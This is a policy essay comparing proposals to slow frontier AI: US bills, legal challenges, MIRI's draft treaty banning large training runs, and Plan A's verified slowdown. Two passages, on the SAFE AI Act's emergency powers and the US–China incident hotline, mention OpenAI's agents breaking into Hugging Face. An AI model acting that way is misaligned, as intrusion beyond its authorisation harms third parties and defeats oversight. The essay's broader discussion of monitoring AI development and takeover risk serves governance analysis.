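The law scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball raise a different problem in their Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating companies instead of models. They point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. The Sanders–Casar definition helps because it applies to systems, but a customer may then be the one who completes a forbidden system, by connecting parts that are each legal.

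A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defined an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The Sanders–Casar summary gives no such threshold for the "advanced AI" that would be paused.

In March, Sanders had proposed an indirect limit, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That would slow the growth of training runs, but existing data centres could keep operating, and one of them, Colossus 2, can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

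### Three bills that regulate instead

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less drastic proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the original, which Obernolte introduced in July with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or had started such a run (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The largest spenders had extra duties, including independent audits. Trahan has since revised the bill,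 and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It contains no binding federal safety standards.

**The MONITOR Act** would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December. In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Both his bill and Trahan's rely on independent organisations for testing.

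**The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft is the only one of the three that deals with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

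If companies may propose their own bounds, the effect of those bounds will depend largely on whether CAISI can reject loose ones. A limit on inputs could resemble the compute cap that Larsen and Dean designed, and CAISI would have the same difficulty telling capabilities research from other work.

### What Amodei asked for and what Anthropic drafted

Amodei's own outline for a law would give the government more control over training than FRONTIER or MONITOR would, because it includes risk assessments at the start of each run and lets the government block training.

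In October, Politico published a much weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

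Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. That is plausible, because the administration had already held back models that summer without having to prove anything of the kind in court. Amodei's essays and Anthropic's bill differ on who has to prove what before a run can go ahead, which is the question that matters most for a slowdown.

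### One training run under each proposal

Suppose an American company uses all of Colossus 2 for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which it expects to produce a much more capable model. At the speed assumed earlier, the run takes about 26 days, or 13 with 8-bit arithmetic. The government has less than a month to learn about the run, decide whether it is too dangerous and stop it.

| Proposal, once fully in force | When the government learns of the run | What it can stop | On what evidence | How fast |
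|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, during the pause | When the agency's monitoring finds it | Training, internal use and release | That the work is advanced AI development | At once |
| Sanders–Casar, after the pause | During the agency's monitoring or review | The same, if the system would be superintelligent | A forecast of the model's abilities | Depends on the agency's rules |
| SAFE AI Act | From evaluators in the company, probably before it starts | Training that exceeds a set bound; internal use; release | Measured growth, inputs or test results | Before the run, if a bound already exists |
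| Amodei's outline | At the start, from the company's risk assessment | Training and release | Unacceptable risk | Before the run, if the company must wait for an answer |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably from the company's filings or an audit | A model judged dangerous | Findings by outside auditors | Probably after training |
| MONITOR Act | At the latest, when the company applies to release the model | Release | Tests of the finished model | After training |
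| Anthropic's October draft | Probably from the company or its evaluators | A model that a court agrees is dangerous | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a court hearing |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule would affect this training run the least because, like California's reporting duty, it applies only when a company releases a model. By then, the company might already have used the model to help build its successor.

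Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness for a different reason. Nobody has tested a model that is still in training, and its developer's expectation that it will be powerful is poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe. A hearing need not take longer than the run, though, because judges can issue emergency orders within days.

The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models. Its sponsors say these powers are meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They are better suited to responding to an attack like the one on Hugging Face than to stopping a training run that has just begun. To stop the run, CAISI would need a bound already in place. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress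 passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated before then.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would at least help the government learn sooner how fast AI is advancing. The bill responds to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which had more than 1,300 signatures by then.

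### Would a ban survive in court?

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, which almost certainly covers training a commercial model on thousands of chips. Legal challenges are more likely to concern free speech, vague wording, the agency's powers and the destruction of property.

American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech since the 1990s, but they let governments regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that much of it is protected, largely because users have rights to speak and to receive speech. Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues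 that it is not, because nobody with free-speech rights is communicating when a model generates text.

Even if Volokh and his co-authors are right, a ban on training looks fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because it would restrict an industrial process regardless of what the model might later write. A licence to release a model is more vulnerable because it resembles a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If courts applied that rule to AI models, MONITOR would need similar procedures. The rule is also the best legal argument for the court hearing in Anthropic's draft, although it would not require the danger to be imminent.

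Criminal laws must give people fair notice of what is forbidden. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime carried a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical case and guess how risky it was. A 20-year sentence for developing a system that could disempower humanity is open to the same objection. Congress could reduce the problem by punishing only people who knew what they were building, but prosecutors would then have to prove what a developer expected from a model before it existed. A compute limit would be much easier to defend against a vagueness challenge.

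The agency could not simply fix a vague definition later, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims powers of vast economic importance. The SAFE AI Act does well on this requirement because it explicitly names limits on capability growth. A regulator that tried to stop a training run under a general power to block dangerous models would have a weaker legal case.

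Companies ordered to destroy a model would demand compensation for a loss of billions. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) favours the government, because the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without paying brewers whose buildings had lost most of their value. But destroying property is harder to defend than lowering its value, so the outcome would be uncertain. The Constitution seems to leave room for a training ban, provided that Congress defines the forbidden runs more precisely than Sanders and Casar do.

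### Staff, proof and moving abroad

A ban that survived in court would still need people able to enforce it. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000, half of what Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all lack agreed technical standards, and that it is unclear who in government should enforce them.

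Licensing makes the shortage of experts worse for companies, because each model has to wait for a review. Under Anthropic's draft, the shortage would hurt the government, which would have to build a case against each model. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is most of the time in frontier AI, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

A company might also move its training to another country. Congress can apply its laws to Americans abroad if it says so clearly, and nobody can quickly move a site like Colossus 2. But over a few years, investors could build the next one elsewhere, with foreign staff and a foreign owner. Sanders and Casar would use export controls and agreements with allies to prevent this.

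Export controls work only if the government knows where chips go. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known of chips being diverted to China through the Singapore company Megaspeed. Nvidia had earlier said that on its visits it found Megaspeed's chips where they were supposed to be.

### The votes

Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators described a similar lack of progress in their own chamber, where the three AI bills Stanciuc found had no timetable (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

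All bills from this Congress lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The SAFE AI Act may therefore have the best prospects, since it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

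Trump has made conflicting statements about AI regulation. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His administration intervenes more than the second statement suggests. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current approach to releases into law.

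The bills have also become tougher, because none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state AI laws, an issue that divided Congress all year. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws, and so would a Senate draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate not to override stronger state laws. They also wanted binding standards set by the government and independent tests before internal use, but not a ban.

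Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a poll of 2,000 adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a halt, and people who agree with a cautious statement may not base their vote on it. A more recent poll by the outlet Transformer also found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

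The companies want regulation, but mostly regulation that lets them keep training frontier models. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models in 2023, and MONITOR would require something similar. Amodei rejects a pause. Some employees support stricter limits than their employers do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, as did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

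### A ban in one country

The best argument for a statutory ban is that it binds every American developer at once, so no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying. Antitrust law would not be an obstacle either. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop under certain conditions and have done nothing meaningful to keep those promises. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is a partial exception, but the companies revised their promises as the conditions came closer to being met. A ban on training also applies before there is a model to steal or misuse.

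Opponents of a ban can reply that regulators should intervene when they have evidence of danger, and that there is hardly any before training, so a ban would stop useful models along with dangerous ones. Supporters would answer that the evidence may come too late, because a company can use a finished model internally before any outsider has tested it. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would partly address both concerns, but only if the law takes effect in time.

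The harder objection is that an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, and a pause of one to three years would last longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI requires cooperation with China, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty required both sides to destroy missiles on a common timetable, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would begin before any agreement existed. Congress could answer the objection by making the pause conditional on matching limits in China, but then the law would not stop any training runs until the two governments had a deal.

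## A draft treaty to ban large training runs

A treaty could bind American and Chinese developers from the same day, which no act of Congress can do. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a complete draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

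### What members would have to do

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft treaty sets a separate limit on post-training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can stop people from improving them much.

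Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be housed at a registered, monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

Members would have 120 days to register every covered cluster. That deadline looks unrealistic given the draft's own appendix, which allows inspectors two years to reach the smallest clusters. Inspectors are expected to reach clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100.

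The draft treaty's most unusual provision would require members to ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training over scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and concede that work on a wholly different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

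An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Its director could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Neither country could loosen the limits alone, but either could block a tightening, which members would need if better algorithms made a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP more dangerous.

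### Five years on sixteen chips

At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 16 chips perform 16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. To reach the ban's threshold they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed. By either estimate, the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach 10²² FLOP within three weeks but would need years to reach the banned range. Two hidden clusters could share the work, so the draft also bans joint training across small sites.

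The 16-chip rule constrains only small hidden clusters. A large data centre such as Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 minutes, so at such sites the treaty would depend on inspectors noticing forbidden training almost as soon as it starts, or on cables too slow for such training.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think a limit that is too high is far worse than one that is too low. The threshold is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some room for better methods. They also want training to stop before anyone produces a model that is dangerous merely to run, since inspectors can tell training from inference more easily than harmful inference from harmless.

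The research ban follows from the same concern. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100 chips today would take about five in a year and less than one in three years. Enforcing the treaty would then require monitoring single chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

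### Too strict for computing, too loose for AI researchers

The right chip limit depends on how well the research ban works. A critic can object that the draft's limit is too strict, since 16 H100s would take about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 64 would take over 120 years. Companies have already reached that scale without a catastrophe. The objection is good if algorithms don't improve, but if methods became a hundred times more efficient, 16 chips could match the results of that run in about five years. The draft's limit therefore suits people who expect some research to continue despite the ban.

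The treaty would be a heavy burden on many people with no interest in superintelligence. The open project Marin could not have trained its latest model, which used two and a half times the permitted compute. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would count as a covered cluster, and so would seven of the newer chips used in Colossus 2. Many universities would have to register their machines or move them to a shared site. Members would need permission to sell non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars, but AI chips would stop getting faster for everyone.

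Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. They also admit that it could leak secrets and creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They reply that racing to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

The draft's age is a more serious weakness. In August 2025 its drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, which makes it easier to let companies keep running them. METR's October 2026 findings at Anthropic suggest that judgement no longer holds. Under the treaty, today's models could keep running on huge numbers of chips, and inspectors would have to make sure that none was inventing better training methods. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make this monitoring harder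 and perhaps impossible. A treaty signed now would need detailed rules on inference, which the draft mostly lacks.

### The American lead and China's interests

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Critics of even a milder slowdown usually argue that China will take over once the slowdown outlasts the American lead. Scher and colleagues agree that China would catch up, and estimate that a Chinese company would do so in about six months if the United States paused alone. If the two countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Lifland also accepts that China would catch up, but he sees the short American lead as a reason to seek a deal with China.

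One reply is that the lead would last longer than it appears, because Chinese companies learn from American models and research. Suppose the lead is eight months and American development stops. If Chinese companies moved at half their present speed without new American work to learn from, they would need 16 months to catch up. The extra eight months would be useful, but the total is still far short of the decades MIRI has in mind. Catching up may also take less than 16 months, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as very inventive even with far less computing power.

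Another reply is that China has its own reasons to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders also worry about disruption, cannot rule out a catastrophe and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether being behind in AI would persuade them to accept a tie. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and other areas, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI threatens them enough to justify such intrusive inspections.

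One of the people behind the plan answered that the trailing side has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. But a treaty needs both sides to want it at the same time. That seems most likely when neither is confident of winning, which is also when the race models predict the deepest cuts in safety.

There is little evidence of what China's leaders think, and the sources cited here don't show support for a halt. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators had been more suspicious that summer. Asia Times (2026) reports their view that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that the administration would tighten its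 controls further. Scholars were more positive after Trump's visit to China in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

China could probably enforce a limit at home. The Carnegie Endowment calls China's AI rules, which require models to be registered and tested, the most extensive in the world, and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. Letting American inspectors into its data centres would be a much bigger step for China.

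### What the state visit produced

Expectations for the talks were modest. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, and the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, hoped the meeting would start to give safety work time to catch up.

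China and the United States both confirmed that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government announced a limit on training or any inspections. n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting everything in AI development to stay exactly as it is.

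A hotline, which Amodei welcomed, could still prevent a crisis. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether China was under attack.

It also fits the gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. Early steps include secure communication, yearly confidential disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and negotiations on limits come later. Advance notice would be a natural next step, because it requires no inspectors and does not stop any training. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

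### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can cheat on a treaty that has no verification. It came into force in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American analysts who suspected the truth could not prove it. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could have complained to the UN Security Council,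 but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Nuclear and chemical treaties rely on inspection, with mixed results:

| Treaty | Parties | Means of detection | Response to breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Intelligence and defectors | None that stopped the Soviet programme |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | Inspectors at over 700 sites, with about 1,400 cameras | Sanctions on North Korea and Iran; sabotage and air strikes against Iran |
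| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 at signing | Inspectors at missile sites, satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2 | Up to 18 inspections a year, satellites | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Inspections of declared sites, surprise inspections on request | Syria lost its vote after using chemical weapons |

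Inspection makes large violations harder to hide, but the response depends on who commits them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions did not make it disarm. When the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, no third party could force a remedy, and the treaty collapsed. An AI treaty would have the same problems, and other countries would have much less time to respond, because a country that expelled its inspectors could finish a large training run within days.

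MIRI's draft treaty is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on surprise inspections. Under the draft, a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every Executive Council member, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested one.

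Scher and colleagues expect each power to also rely on its own intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body collects. That may be enough for registered data centres, which would have inspectors on site. But American officials could suspect that a hidden data centre exists and have no access to it, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

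A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or demand that the violator give up chips, but only if both the United States and China agreed.

If such measures failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined or that left. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

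Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran as precedents for the threat. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and in June 2025 both countries bombed its nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a data centre in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries. It might deter a third country from trying to overtake the two leaders, but it offers little protection if one of the leaders cheats.

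The draft also requires members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller than the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, could therefore become grounds for an air strike, although the draft requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

The evidence might also be wrong, since the sensors that detect training give false alarms. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its writer points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas experts would argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government that wanted to attack for other reasons could exploit that uncertainty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, and the council would review them, but an attacker on the council could veto a finding against itself.

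Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that open rules deter violators and make abuse harder. That is a reasonable argument for members, but non-members have not accepted the rules, and international lawyers have long disputed whether self-defence permits an attack before a threat has appeared.

### Plan A and the case against a halt

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its central demand as a "verified slowdown" agreed by the major powers. Like MIRI's treaty, it depends on finding nearly all the world's chips and moving them to sites that both countries can audit. But companies would keep training better models, under a limit that the two countries raise together.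 In the mid-2030s, the companies would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Banned | Allowed up to a shared, rising ceiling | Allowed, with safety checks and waiting periods |
| Time gained | Possibly decades | About ten years | A year or two, he hopes |
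| China's role | Joint leader with a veto | Equal partner | Partner as far as others can verify its compliance, under continued export controls |

Plan A is shorter partly because its designers expect agreements to decay. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after less than three years. The designers also assume each side will hide some chips. They believe inspectors could account for 98.5% of chips and that the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

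The missing 1.5% amounts to 15,000 chips for every million a country owns. At the H100's speed, 15,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. The plan is therefore safe only if gaining a decisive advantage takes far more than one such run. Plan A would also make AI research public, so a hidden project could use every discovery made outside it.

Critics find the political provisions weaker than the technical ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lets each country destroy the other's computing power but gives them no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, the American president and Xi shout, threaten and bargain over whether to ban a new training method. MIRI's council has a clearer rule, because the limits stay in place when the two countries disagree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*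 that monitoring can reveal a breach without giving a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed. This problem applies to both plans.

Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The September summit suggests he is right that a halt isn't feasible for now, and MIRI would agree that no government is ready to sign. Whether a halt is desirable depends largely on how long safety research will take. A treaty that could last decades would sacrifice far too much if a year or two is enough, but if the research takes many years, his slower pace would end before it was done. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that alone would not stop its rivals.

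Lifland favours an immediate pause, before that question is settled, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, so that the two could negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what it was offered, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.
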